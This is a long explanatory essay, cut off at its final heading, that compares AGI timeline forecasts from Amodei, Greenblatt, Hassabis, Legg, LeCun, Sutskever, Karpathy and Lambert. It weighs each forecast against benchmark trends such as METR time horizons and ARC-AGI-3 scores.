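Amodei divides his 10% doubt about the next ten years roughly in half. One half covers disasters from outside, such as turmoil at several companies or an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories. The other half concerns tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. In reinforcement learning, a program can reward a model for code that passes its tests, but no program can test whether a novel is good. Patel replied that worrying about this suggests the models don't really generalise. Amodei said they already carry skills over from work that is easy to check to work that is hard to check, and that the bad outcome is that they do so only partly. The evidence from 2026 so far looks a lot like that outcome, with rapid gains on checkable work and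 weaker results where success depends on judgement.

They also disagreed about learning on the job. Patel's video editors spend months learning his taste and his audience's, and he can't teach a model that way. Amodei answered that a model can read a million words at once, which would take a person days or weeks, and that this ability and broad training may together be enough. Patel pointed out that the amount a model can read at once had hardly grown in two years, and that people report worse results when the text is very long. Amodei called that an engineering problem. He also saw a good chance that within a year or two companies would build models that keep learning as they work.

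The speed of adoption is also uncertain, but it affects what powerful AI does to the world rather than when it exists. Amodei thinks trillions in revenue might follow the technology by a year or two, or at most five. Even an easy product like Claude Code needs approval from a customer's lawyers and security staff, and then managers must plan how to roll it out to 3,000 developers. Patel called this "cope", arguing that an AI can read all of a company's messages in minutes and that companies hire people all the time, which is much more trouble than adopting AI. Whoever is right, slow adoption wouldn't explain a missed date, because the forecast is about what a system can do and Anthropic would be the first to use it.

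### Greenblatt's case against early 2027

Greenblatt first turned the definition into something one could check. In his post for Redwood Research he took powerful AI to mean a system that could do three things:

- run AI research and development with virtually no human help, at least as fast as people do it now
- do virtually all the remote research work of any given company in most scientific fields
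- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

If AI clearly can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, he would count the forecast as false. The first is the easiest to judge, at least for people who work at an AI company.

He doubted the forecast mainly because the trends were too slow. As of November 2025, METR's trend suggested that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 50% of the time on tasks that take people 16 hours, and 80% of the time on tasks that take them three hours. He expected agents to do worse than that on ordinary work inside a company, and thought that automating all of engineering would require much greater ability. Even after engineering was automated, powerful AI might be another one to four years away, because AI often takes more than a year to go from beating decent professionals to beating all of them, and the last few missing skills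 may be especially hard to train.

He considered several ways progress could beat the trend. AI might speed up its own development, but he estimated that making engineers ten times as fast would make AI progress only about 70% faster. A breakthrough might help, but breakthroughs big enough to break a trend seem to happen about once a decade. The time horizon might start growing faster than exponentially, but that would have to happen almost immediately. He was more sympathetic to people who distrust the trend altogether. They argue that AI could barely act as a software agent eighteen months earlier, so another eighteen months could bring almost anything. Their argument made him less certain, but it didn't bring his estimate near 50%.

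### How his milestones turned out

Anthropic had published few predictions for the months before early 2027, so Greenblatt worked some out himself. He started from *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues in which something like powerful AI arrives in September 2027. He judged that AI systems in October 2025 were about as capable as the scenario had predicted for June 2025, 27 months before powerful AI arrives. Anthropic's date left 17 months, so he compressed the scenario's remaining events into about 60% of the time. Anthropic never endorsed the resulting milestones.

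| Due | Greenblatt's milestone | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Agents usually finish day-long engineering tasks; engineers work 1.8 times as fast | Roughly met on time |
| June 2026 | Agents usually finish two-week tasks; engineers work almost 3 times as fast | Missed on task length; speed disputed |
| September 2026 | Agents usually finish tasks of many months; engineers work 5 times as fast | Missed on task length; speed disputed |
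| October or November 2026 | Agents usually finish huge, easily checked software projects from scratch | At least partly met, apparently early |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | Missed |
| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research and development | Not yet due |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI | Not yet due |

The March result uses Greenblatt's rule of thumb, which halves METR's 50% horizon to estimate the length of task that agents can do inside an AI company. Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours becomes eight, or one working day. Todd's 30 to 40 hours becomes 15 to 20, or about two working days, but the June milestone was two weeks. Task length would have had to double every 27 days to go from one day to two weeks between March and June. At the actual pace of one doubling about every four months, agents will reach the June 2026 milestone in the summer of 2027,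 after the forecast date for powerful AI.

Greenblatt was too cautious as well. The trend he relied on put METR's horizon at 16 hours by the end of 2026, but Mythos Preview reached that in March. He expected December to look like the March milestone, so progress ran about nine months ahead of his forecast. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering) forecasts faster progress in 2026 than in 2025, revising an earlier expectation that it would be a bit slower.

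The speed of engineers is much harder to score. Anthropic's staff reported in an April survey that AI made them about four times as productive, while Greenblatt estimated about 1.7 times. He plainly didn't believe the higher number. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a later post of his whose title says he would "radically shorten" his timelines if it were true. But METR's November study estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. If making engineers ten times faster adds only 70% to progress, a doubling would mean that the company had passed even the September milestone. More likely, that conversion is wrong or agents are helping with more than engineering. METR's estimate is the best remaining reason not to dismiss the forecast.

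Anthropic's forecast is still very unlikely to come true, and Greenblatt's 6% estimate now looks too high. Seven months before his deadline, agents at OpenAI failed more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By Anthropic's own count, Claude led about a quarter of the company's research and development in August.

Anthropic should lose some credibility, but not all of it, if powerful AI doesn't arrive by early 2027. A reader who had trusted Anthropic's 50% forecast and Greenblatt's 6% equally should then reduce her trust in Anthropic's view from one half to about 35% (0.25 / (0.25 + 0.47)). Greenblatt mostly wants the company to admit any error and, next time, to publish predictions for the months before the target date.

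### Do the dates always recede?

A common complaint about AGI forecasts is that the predicted date stays the same distance away, and Amodei's record gives this some support. In March 2025, the middle of Anthropic's forecast window was around the start of 2027, about 21 months ahead. In January 2026, the middle of Amodei's "1–2 years" was July 2027, so the date had slipped by seven months in ten months. The middle of the "one to three" years he gave Patel soon afterwards is early 2028, which means the date slipped by more time than had passed. His 2023 forecast isn't comparable because it was for a much lower level of capability, and it came true.

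A forecast date can slip without the forecaster having been wrong. Amodei gave Patel even odds within three years and 90% within ten, which match a constant chance of 21% a year. Someone who believes in a constant yearly chance will keep saying "three years" until the event happens. Amodei instead describes a smooth climb towards a threshold, and someone who can see both should be able to name a date and stick to it. If his date keeps moving, the most likely explanation is that he can see the climb but not how high the threshold is.

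Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has a worse record because his forecasts allowed less room for error. In 2020 he said that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In March 2024 he wrote that it would probably be smarter than any single human "next year". Both deadlines passed in 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 could reliably do software tasks of about half an hour. By early 2026 he expected AGI by the end of that year, and by the standard he set in 2024 he is about to miss again. This record is good evidence against Musk's judgement of dates. It is much weaker evidence about Amodei, who uses a different definition and puts wide margins around his guesses, and it is no evidence about whether AGI will arrive in 2029.

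Amodei's dates also do not represent the views of his staff. When Greenblatt wrote his critique, he knew of only two people at Anthropic with timelines this short, Amodei and co-founder Jack Clark, though he thought many of their colleagues had only somewhat longer ones. Julian Schrittwieser, while at Anthropic, made predictions for the end of 2027 that fall well short of a country of geniuses. In June 2026, the company forecast that AI would do weeks-long tasks in 2027. This is milder than its 2025 forecast, because it would satisfy only one of the six parts of Amodei's definition.

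## Google DeepMind's estimate of around 2030

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has moved his forecast for AGI closer, while Amodei's dates for powerful AI have slipped. In January 2026 Hassabis saw a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, and by October he expected it within two to three years. His co-founder Shane Legg, the lab's chief AGI scientist, has kept the same date for more than a decade. He sees a 50% chance by 2028 of what he calls "minimal AGI", a lower standard. These are personal forecasts. The closest thing to a company position is a 2025 safety paper by DeepMind researchers, which calls very capable systems plausible by 2030.

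### Legg's unchanged date

Legg's forecast began around the turn of the century, when he read the inventor Ray Kurzweil and concluded that computing power and data would keep growing exponentially for decades. He expected that growth to make it more and more worthwhile to invent learning algorithms that could use both. He also predicted, correctly, that by the 2020s a machine could train on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime.

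In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, he gave roughly human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. In December 2025 he told the mathematician Hannah Fry, on Google DeepMind's podcast, that he still put the chance at 50% by 2028.

Legg's forecast has become bolder because he has kept the same date while years passed without AGI. If his 2011 probability rises evenly between 2018 and 2028, it grows by four percentage points a year and reaches 38% by the end of 2025. AGI had not arrived by then, and only 12 of the remaining 62 points fall between 2026 and 2028, so his 2011 forecast implies a 19% chance of AGI in those years. Legg says 50%. Either the progress since 2011 has made him much more confident about the next few years, or he is now forecasting something easier.

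He may be doing some of both, because he now divides human-level AI into stages. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the kinds of thinking we would expect of a typical person. Full AGI, which he expects some years later, can do everything any human mind has done, including rare feats such as inventing a new theory in physics. Superintelligence goes well beyond full AGI.

Legg has also proposed a test for the first stage. A system would first attempt a large set of tasks on which typical human performance is known. If it passed, a team would spend months looking for any other mental task that ordinary people can do and the system can't. If they found none, he would call it AGI for practical purposes. Most benchmarks don't include such a search, so a company can train for them. The search also means that a system would fail if it had even one persistent weakness at an ordinary task.

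Hassabis defines AGI more strictly, as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). That range includes Einstein's abilities, so this definition is close to Legg's full AGI. A system could fulfil Legg's forecast in 2028 and still fall short of Hassabis's definition for years.

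### How Hassabis's date moved

| When Hassabis spoke | What he said about AGI | Dates this implies |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Five to ten years away | End of 2030 to end of 2035 |
| January 2026, panel at Davos | Even odds by the end of the decade | Median around 2030 |
| May 2026 | Around 2030, possibly sooner | About 2030 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years away | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

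Press accounts of Hassabis's remarks at the World Economic Forum in Davos conflict. Some give the end of the decade and others five to ten years. On his panel with Amodei, the moderator reminded him that a year earlier he had given a 50% chance of a system with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade, and he answered that he was still on about the same timeline. The longer range matches what he had told Axios in December. The two forecasts are inconsistent, because a range of five to ten years starts around the end of the decade, when the panel answer implies a 50% chance that such a system already exists. The panel answer is the better guide to his view because it includes a probability.

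How much he seems to have changed his mind depends on which earlier forecast is used. The middle of his forecast moved about four years closer in ten months if measured from the five-to-ten-year range, and a year or two closer if measured from his estimate on the panel. In October he told *The Wall Street Journal*'s magazine, "I'm updating nearer and nearer", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). The magazine gave his earlier estimate as three to five years, so the change was even smaller by its account. He attached no probability to the new range.

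Tom's Guide attributes part of his confidence to progress in agents, which he described in May as practice for AGI. He also acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously, which is a reason to discount his tone and perhaps the early end of his range. However, he doesn't seem to be using early dates to get strict laws passed, as he also said that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation".

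Since August, Hassabis has been chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and has chaired DeepMind without running it day to day, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026).

Hassabis now expects full AGI sooner than Legg does. If full AGI arrives in 2028 or 2029 and minimal AGI has only a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, the two stages would have to come almost together, but Legg expects years between them.

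### What DeepMind assumed in 2025

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which Legg co-wrote, sets out the beliefs about AI progress that DeepMind bases its safety research on. The paper focuses on systems that match or beat the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. This standard is well above minimal AGI, but it doesn't require matching the rarest human feats.

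Shah and colleagues find it plausible that such systems will exist by 2030. This claim is much weaker than Hassabis's estimate of even odds, and it could still be true if 2030 passed without AGI.

DeepMind's researchers expect companies to reach human-level AI with methods like today's, using more computing power, more data and better algorithms. They also see no reason for progress to stop there, since AI already far exceeds people in narrow fields such as the board game Go. If they are right, people will at some point be unable to check an AI's work unaided, so DeepMind wants to develop ways for AI systems to help check one another.

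Another assumption is that progress is roughly continuous, meaning that a modest increase in computing power and research effort won't produce a sudden leap in general ability. This would let researchers test safety methods on today's models and expect those methods to work on slightly better ones. But the assumption is about progress relative to computing power and research effort, not over time, so if a company increased both tenfold in six months, its models could improve enormously in that period without contradicting it.

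Research effort could increase that fast if AI did the research, which Shah and colleagues consider possible. Their assumptions therefore allow much better systems to follow very soon after the first ones at the top-1% level.

### The abilities Hassabis says are missing

In an April 2026 interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator, Hassabis said that models still could not keep learning, had weak memories and reasoned unreliably. At other times he has also listed long-term planning, an understanding of the physical world and the ability to invent new hypotheses as gaps. Some of these gaps narrowed a great deal during 2026.

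**Learning after training.** Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. The company then usually freezes them. A model can use what is in its context window, the text it can read at once, but it retains nothing when that text is gone. Continuing to train it on each new experience works badly because storing something new can damage older skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Developers mostly get around this by having agents write notes and read them later. That works for facts, such as a customer's address, but much less well for skills that are hard to put into words. An ordinary person can learn a new job in a few months, so even minimal AGI probably needs some way to keep learning after training.

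ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests a short-term version of this ability. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and their score depends partly on how few moves they need. People can solve every game. When the test came out in March 2026, the highest score by a leading model was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July.

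In September the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% on the same day with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the context window. The foundation treats the first score as the fair comparison with other models, and says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

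The 37-point difference suggests that most of Astra's remaining failures came from losing track of what it had already seen rather than from being unable to work out the rules. Better software around a model can therefore make up for some of its weak memory. But Astra's weights don't change as it plays, so a perfect score doesn't show that it can build up a skill over months. The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months looks like the sort of leap that DeepMind assumed wouldn't happen, but it may reflect steady improvement, because scores can jump suddenly once models are just good enough to finish the games.

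Much of long-term planning is noticing that something has gone wrong and changing course, because a long project fails if an early mistake goes unnoticed. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never repairs an error, will complete 100 steps in a row only 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9%, it succeeds 90% of the time. METR's time horizons show that agents have become much better at this kind of planning on software tasks, moving from work that takes people minutes to work that takes days. Hassabis's definition would also include plans that take people months or years, such as running a research programme. Nobody has a good test of such plans, since grading one would take about as long as carrying it out.

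Models are inconsistent: they solve very hard mathematics problems and still make elementary mistakes. Some inconsistency is much easier to fix than the rest. If a model fails a random 10% of its attempts, a second try cuts the failure rate to 1%, provided that someone can tell a good answer from a bad one. If it always fails at the same 10% of tasks, trying again doesn't help. Both models would average 90%, but Legg's search for remaining weaknesses would quickly find the second model's failures. That is a good reason to think that consistency matters as much for his forecast as for Hassabis's.

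**Models of the physical world.** A world model predicts what will happen next, given the current situation and an action, such as where a cup will end up if a robot pushes it. Language models learn some of this from text and images, but people learn much of it by handling things. Google announced its latest world model, Genie 4, on 27 October. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) quotes Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that Genie 4 simulates realistic, interactive worlds in real time and is an important building block for training robots and agents.

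Robots could practise in a world generated by Genie far more cheaply than in a real kitchen. But a simulation can look right and still have the wrong physics. If cups slid too easily in it, a robot would learn the wrong grip. Robots that learned a task in Genie and then did it in an ordinary house would be convincing evidence that the physics is accurate enough for training.

At Davos, Hassabis said that coming up with a question or theory is harder than answering an existing question. He proposes an "Einstein test", in which developers train a model only on knowledge from before one of Einstein's discoveries and see whether it makes the discovery itself. In Free Press Journal's account, the model has knowledge up to 1911 and has to find general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, while in Exame's, the knowledge stops in 1901 and the model has to reach his results of 1905.

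A model trained with the later cut-off would have a large hint, because by 1911 Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable and used it to predict that gravity bends light. The model would still have to find the geometry that turns this idea into a theory. Both versions of the test are also hard to run, because far less text survives from before 1911 than the trillions of words on which companies train models today. A model might therefore fail because it had too little training data, rather than because it couldn't produce original ideas.

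No system has passed anything like this test. By the summer of 2026, agents had made real discoveries by settling open mathematical questions, but people had posed those questions. This looks like the largest remaining gap between the systems of 2026 and Hassabis's definition. It's also the hardest to predict a date for, because nobody can say how close a model is to its first important idea. It matters much less for Legg's definition, since most people never invent a scientific theory.

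If the other four gaps closed by 2028 and this one stayed open, Legg would be right and Hassabis wrong. Some researchers think closing all five will take a new method rather than more scaling.

### What Google's leaders said in October 2026

Google released its Gemini 4 Argon model on 13 October and announced a stronger one, Carbon, on 28 October (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Two of its leaders said on these occasions that AI was speeding up Google's own AI research.

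In a video that Google published on 14 October, co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was entering a cycle of recursive self-improvement. He described researchers and models working together on the next model, according to Jawa Pos' *Sergey Brin Sebut AI Google Memasuki Fase Perbaikan Diri* (2026). He said Google would be a couple of models further on by the time people watched the video. Carbon came out of that process two weeks later, and employees had already been testing it. But two releases close together may only mean that Google had been developing both at once.

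On Alphabet's earnings call on 28 October, Pichai said he expected the next twelve months to bring "continued acceleration because of RSI", as quoted by Search Engine Journal. He called Argon "a huge point of inflection" for Google's programmers. Teams working on Chrome, advertising and search had used it to ship 35% more code with 30% fewer errors, according to Free Press Journal's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*. These gains are large, but they concern ordinary software, and Pichai was speaking to investors who wanted to know what Alphabet was getting for its spending.

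*Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) contrasts Brin's remarks with DeepMind's own safety report on Argon, which is much more reserved. DeepMind surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists and found no meaningful speed-up in the AI research process as a whole. AI writes more than 75% of the lab's working code, but people still choose the research directions, design the experiments and work out why a training run has gone wrong. Argon solved only about half of the tasks in one of DeepMind's internal tests.

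The share of code changes that DeepMind's staff handed over entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. A person still checked every change before release. The share will pass half in early 2028 if it keeps growing by the same percentage each month, or in spring 2030 if it keeps growing by the same number of percentage points. Five months of data aren't enough to tell which is more likely.

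DeepMind also combines 92 tests into an index to track how fast Gemini is improving. The index has risen by 0.118 points a month since 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference is not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributes to more investment and computing power rather than to help from AI. Rijo reports that Alphabet's shared AI research costs rose 71% to $7.7 billion in the quarter, which fits that explanation.

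Brin and DeepMind can both be right, because models can help build their successors without making the whole process much faster. Pichai's wording is harder to reconcile with the report. He was predicting the coming year, which the report doesn't cover, but "continue" implies that acceleration had already begun, and DeepMind had found no clear sign of it two weeks earlier. Neither Brin nor Pichai gave a date for AGI.

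Even if the faster pace is real, it would bring the estimate forward by only about a year. Suppose Hassabis's estimate of even odds of AGI by the end of 2030 assumed the old rate of improvement. On 1 April 2026, that left four and three quarter years of progress at the old rate. At 1.3 times that rate, the same progress would take about three years and eight months, until around the end of 2029, which is just after the range Hassabis gave in October. To reach AGI in 2028, Google would need the further acceleration that Pichai predicts, or AGI would have to be closer than Hassabis thought in January.

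## Researchers inside the industry who expect slower progress

Several of the people who did most to create today's AI think the dates from Anthropic and Google DeepMind are years too early. The three in the table all worked at leading AI companies but had left by the time they made their forecasts.

| Who, and where he worked at the time | When he spoke | Forecast | Dates this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
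| Andrej Karpathy, Eureka Labs (an education start-up) | October 2025 | Agents that can work like an employee in about a decade | About 2035 |
| Ilya Sutskever, Safe Superintelligence | November 2025 | A system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years | Late 2030 to late 2045 |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs and New York University | April 2026 | No human-level AI within five years | After April 2031 |

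### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award for work behind much of modern computer vision, and he was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded AMI Labs. His argument goes like this:

1. To plan well, a system has to predict what its actions will do.
2. Language models learn to predict text, which is much more predictable than the physical world.
3. Larger models and more text won't teach them how the physical world works.
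4. So language models alone will never reach human-level intelligence.

He supports this by comparing the data that models and children learn from, as Kiến Thức's *"Bố già AI" bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh* reports. A typical large model trains on about 20 trillion tokens (fragments of words), or 60 terabytes of text at three bytes per token. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and her eyes send her brain roughly two megabytes a second, for a total of about 115 terabytes. By this count, the child has taken in more data than the model, including how things fall, roll and break.

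But children born blind receive none of this visual data and still learn to reason, so the number of terabytes can't be what matters. LeCun also often points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few hours. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever suggested to Patel that evolution may explain much of this, because it gave people excellent vision.

AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion, is trying to build a world model that learns from video and other data. Some video models predict every pixel of the next frame. Much of that detail, such as how each leaf on a tree will move, is impossible to predict and not worth knowing. According to Fortune (2026), LeCun wants his models to predict at a higher level of abstraction, so that they might forecast where a car will go without predicting how the leaves will move.

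In a lecture at Brown University, LeCun said that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, without having reached it (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he was still calling language models a dead end in July. In October he told a meeting in Seoul that no robot could match a ten-year-old and no car could yet drive itself everywhere, according to *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (The Korea Times, 2026).

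Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games rose from almost nothing in March 2026 to more than 60% in September, which fits LeCun's argument worse than any other 2026 result. A model that couldn't predict the effect of its moves would do very badly at these games. But the games are tidy and take place on a screen, and LeCun grants that language models excel at predictable work such as coding and mathematics. A robot that could clean an unfamiliar kitchen would be much stronger evidence against his argument.

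Most of the early forecasts don't depend on whether LeCun is right about the physical world. Amodei's powerful AI has no body, and most office work happens on a computer. LeCun's concession about coding and mathematics is also important, because those are a large part of AI research. Language models could help researchers build the world models he thinks are necessary, and Google already has a world model, Genie 4. So he could be right about which method will work and still be wrong about the next five years. He expects a long wait mainly because AI has turned out harder than researchers thought throughout its 70-year history.

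### Sutskever and the missing way of learning

Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist before he co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI). He told Patel he was puzzled that models do very well on hard tests but fail at simple things. For example, a model asked to fix a bug introduces a second one, and when it fixes the second it brings back the first.

Sutskever blames poor generalisation, meaning that models are much worse than people at applying what they have learned to new situations. He compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first. He suspects companies make this worse by designing practice tasks that look like the tests they want to score well on.

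Evolution may explain why people are good at seeing and moving, but people also learn algebra and programming well, which their distant ancestors didn't need. Sutskever infers that people have a better way of learning than current AI systems do, and that a machine could have it too. He says he has ideas about how it works but can't discuss them.

He argues that models generalise much worse than people, that adding computing power won't fix this, and that nobody has yet built a system with the better way of learning. He concludes that AI has returned to an "age of research" like the years from 2012 to 2020, before companies discovered that they could make steady progress by scaling up. His range is 15 years wide, probably because a trend line can't be used to predict when someone will have the right idea.

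Sutskever expects greater use of value functions. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before it receives a grade, and it learns nothing until then. A value function estimates along the way how well things are going, just as a chess player can tell that losing a piece was a mistake before the game ends. He thinks this would make training more efficient, but he doesn't think it is what current methods are missing.

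Three days after the interview came out, he clarified that scaling would keep improving models without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). His forecast for current methods was now less pessimistic, but his dates hadn't changed.

Sutskever has a commercial interest in this view, as LeCun has in his. SSI had raised $3 billion, while Patel cited estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, so SSI can compete only if good ideas matter more than the largest computers. Past research gives his view some support. Researchers trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that began the age of research, on two graphics chips. The paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 chips in any experiment. But Sutskever agreed with Patel that the transformer became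 standard only after people had tested it with increasing computing power.

METR's tests from November 2026 support both sides. Models did much better on work that a computer can check than on work that needs judgement, which is the sort of uneven ability Sutskever described. But they had also improved over the year at one task that needs judgement, designing AI evaluations. If companies can keep making gains like that, poor generalisation may matter less than he thinks, because a company could give a model 10,000 hours of practice at every important job instead of needing one that learns a job in 100 hours.

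### Karpathy's march of nines

Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025 he told Patel, in *AGI is still a decade away*, that nobody would yet hire an agent in place of an employee or an intern, because agents "just don't work". He said they weren't intelligent enough, used computers badly and couldn't remember what people told them. He thought solving these problems would take about a decade, an estimate he based on intuition after 15 years of watching other people's predictions fail.

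Karpathy also draws a more specific argument from his experience with self-driving cars. A truck at Carnegie Mellon University drove itself in 1986, and Waymo, Google's sister company, gave him a flawless ride in about 2014, yet driverless cars were still rare in 2025. Something that works 90% of the time makes a good demonstration, but a product may need to work 99% or 99.9% of the time, or better. Karpathy says each extra nine takes as much work as the one before, which he calls a "march of nines". He argues that production software also needs many nines, because one mistake can expose millions of people's personal data. If agents are only at the start of this process, they still need much more work to become reliable enough.

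Small differences in reliability matter most on long tasks. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, its chance of finishing n steps is p^n.

| Success per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Number of steps it can finish half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | about 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

Each extra nine of reliability lets the agent do tasks about ten times as long. If each nine takes the same amount of time to gain, task length grows exponentially, which is what METR has measured. A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, or 23 months at METR's original rate of one doubling every seven months. Karpathy says Tesla gained two or three nines in five years, or one every 20 to 30 months. So the slow progress he describes and the exponential growth METR measured can be the same rate of improvement.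 At the recent rate of one doubling every four months, each nine takes about 13 months.

They disagree about how much reliability an agent needs. In March 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could do 16-hour tasks about half the time. To do them 99% of the time, an agent would have to make mistakes about 69 times less often, which would take until spring 2028 at the faster rate and autumn 2029 at the slower one. Reaching 99.9% would take until spring 2029 at the faster rate and autumn 2031 at the slower one. By this arithmetic, Karpathy's estimate of a decade looks too long unless an employee's work requires much longer tasks or even higher reliability.

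### When mistakes are not independent

The calculation relies on the unrealistic assumptions that a mistake is equally likely at every step of every task and that the agent never corrects one.

An agent that makes mistakes on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten of them effectively succeeds on 99.9% of steps. It would finish 100 steps 90% of the time, compared with 37% without the corrections. Correcting mistakes is easier in software, where an agent can run a test and try again, than in driving, where a car can't undo a collision. But an agent has to notice its mistake first. Karpathy complained in early 2026 that models make wrong assumptions and keep building on them without checking, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*.

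Mistakes also tend to cluster in tasks that the agent doesn't understand. If an agent makes no mistakes on nine tasks out of ten and gets a tenth of the steps wrong on the other, its average accuracy is still 99% per step, but it will finish 90% of 100-step tasks.

METR's results suggest that mistakes do bunch in this way. If mistakes were independent, an agent's 80% time horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). For Claude Opus 4.5 it was less than a tenth, and for Mythos Preview about a quarter. When mistakes bunch, an agent can do some long tasks earlier than it would if mistakes were independent, but short tasks remain unreliable for longer. This pattern matches Naam's data on real research, and it means 99% reliability will probably arrive later than the dates above.

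Patel doubted that self-driving cars were a good guide to office work. Much of the effort on them went into basic perception and common sense, he said, and language models already have some of both. A company can also copy a model cheaply, whereas each new robotaxi requires another car. Karpathy agreed that software is far easier to change than anything physical, but he didn't think models generalised well enough for the basic problems to count as solved.

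### How far Karpathy has changed his mind

Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents within weeks. In November 2025 he wrote about 80% of his code by hand, and in December agents wrote about 80% of it. NewsX's *Who is Andrej Karpathy?* quotes him as saying that agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". An agent built him a video dashboard for his home cameras in 30 minutes, which he said would have taken a weekend three months earlier.

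However, he also wrote that people should watch agents "like a hawk" on code that matters, because they make subtle conceptual errors and may write 1,000 lines where 100 would do. Agents still need human direction, judgement and taste, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*. In these remarks he gave no new date for an agent that could replace an employee, but his view of how useful an agent can be before it is reliable had changed. The software company that He and colleagues studied came to rely on agents in a similar way, and let more of their code through without human review.

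In May 2026 Karpathy joined Anthropic's pre-training team, which runs the huge training runs that give Claude its core knowledge. He was to help launch a group that uses Claude to speed up pre-training research, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). The job suggests that he thinks agents can now contribute to AI research, but he may have joined without agreeing with the chief executive's timeline.

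Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, by contrast, said in July 2026 that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. He had predicted an AI mid-level engineer for 2025, while Karpathy had been prepared to wait a decade, so similar agents could disappoint Zuckerberg and impress Karpathy.

### Faster engineering without general superintelligence

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, agrees with the optimists about engineering but doesn't expect it to lead to general superintelligence. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) writes that the results of much of the work of training and running models are easy to measure. An agent can change the software, check whether each chip processes more text per second, and keep the change if it does. He therefore expects models to become superhuman at this kind of engineering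 within a few years. He also thinks it reasonable to predict that some pre-training research, at least the choice of a model's design and data, will be automated in two to three years (between late 2028 and late 2029).

But these gains have a limit. Once the software uses nearly all of a chip's capacity, further savings have to come from designing chips and models together, which takes longer. Making a model faster and cheaper to run also doesn't change what kind of model it is. Lambert concludes that AI could become superhuman at mathematics and coding without becoming superhuman at other valuable work. He thinks so many researchers at AI companies expect AI to outdo them soon because they see how quickly it is taking over the engineering in their jobs.

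Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon fits Lambert's argument, since senior staff saw no meaningful speed-up in research even though AI was writing most of the code. But that finding comes from one small survey at an early stage, and Lambert is forecasting the next few years.

The weak point in Lambert's argument is the assumption that faster experiments won't lead to a different kind of model. He writes that coding agents have already made research much easier and that good ideas are becoming more valuable. If so, researchers can test many more ideas, including candidates for the better way of learning that Sutskever is looking for. If agents doubled the speed of that search from the start of 2027, Sutskever's range of late 2030 to late 2045 would become the end of 2028 to the middle of 2036. Lambert may be right that the search will still fail, but faster engineering makes success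 more likely.

### Outside forecasters are slower still

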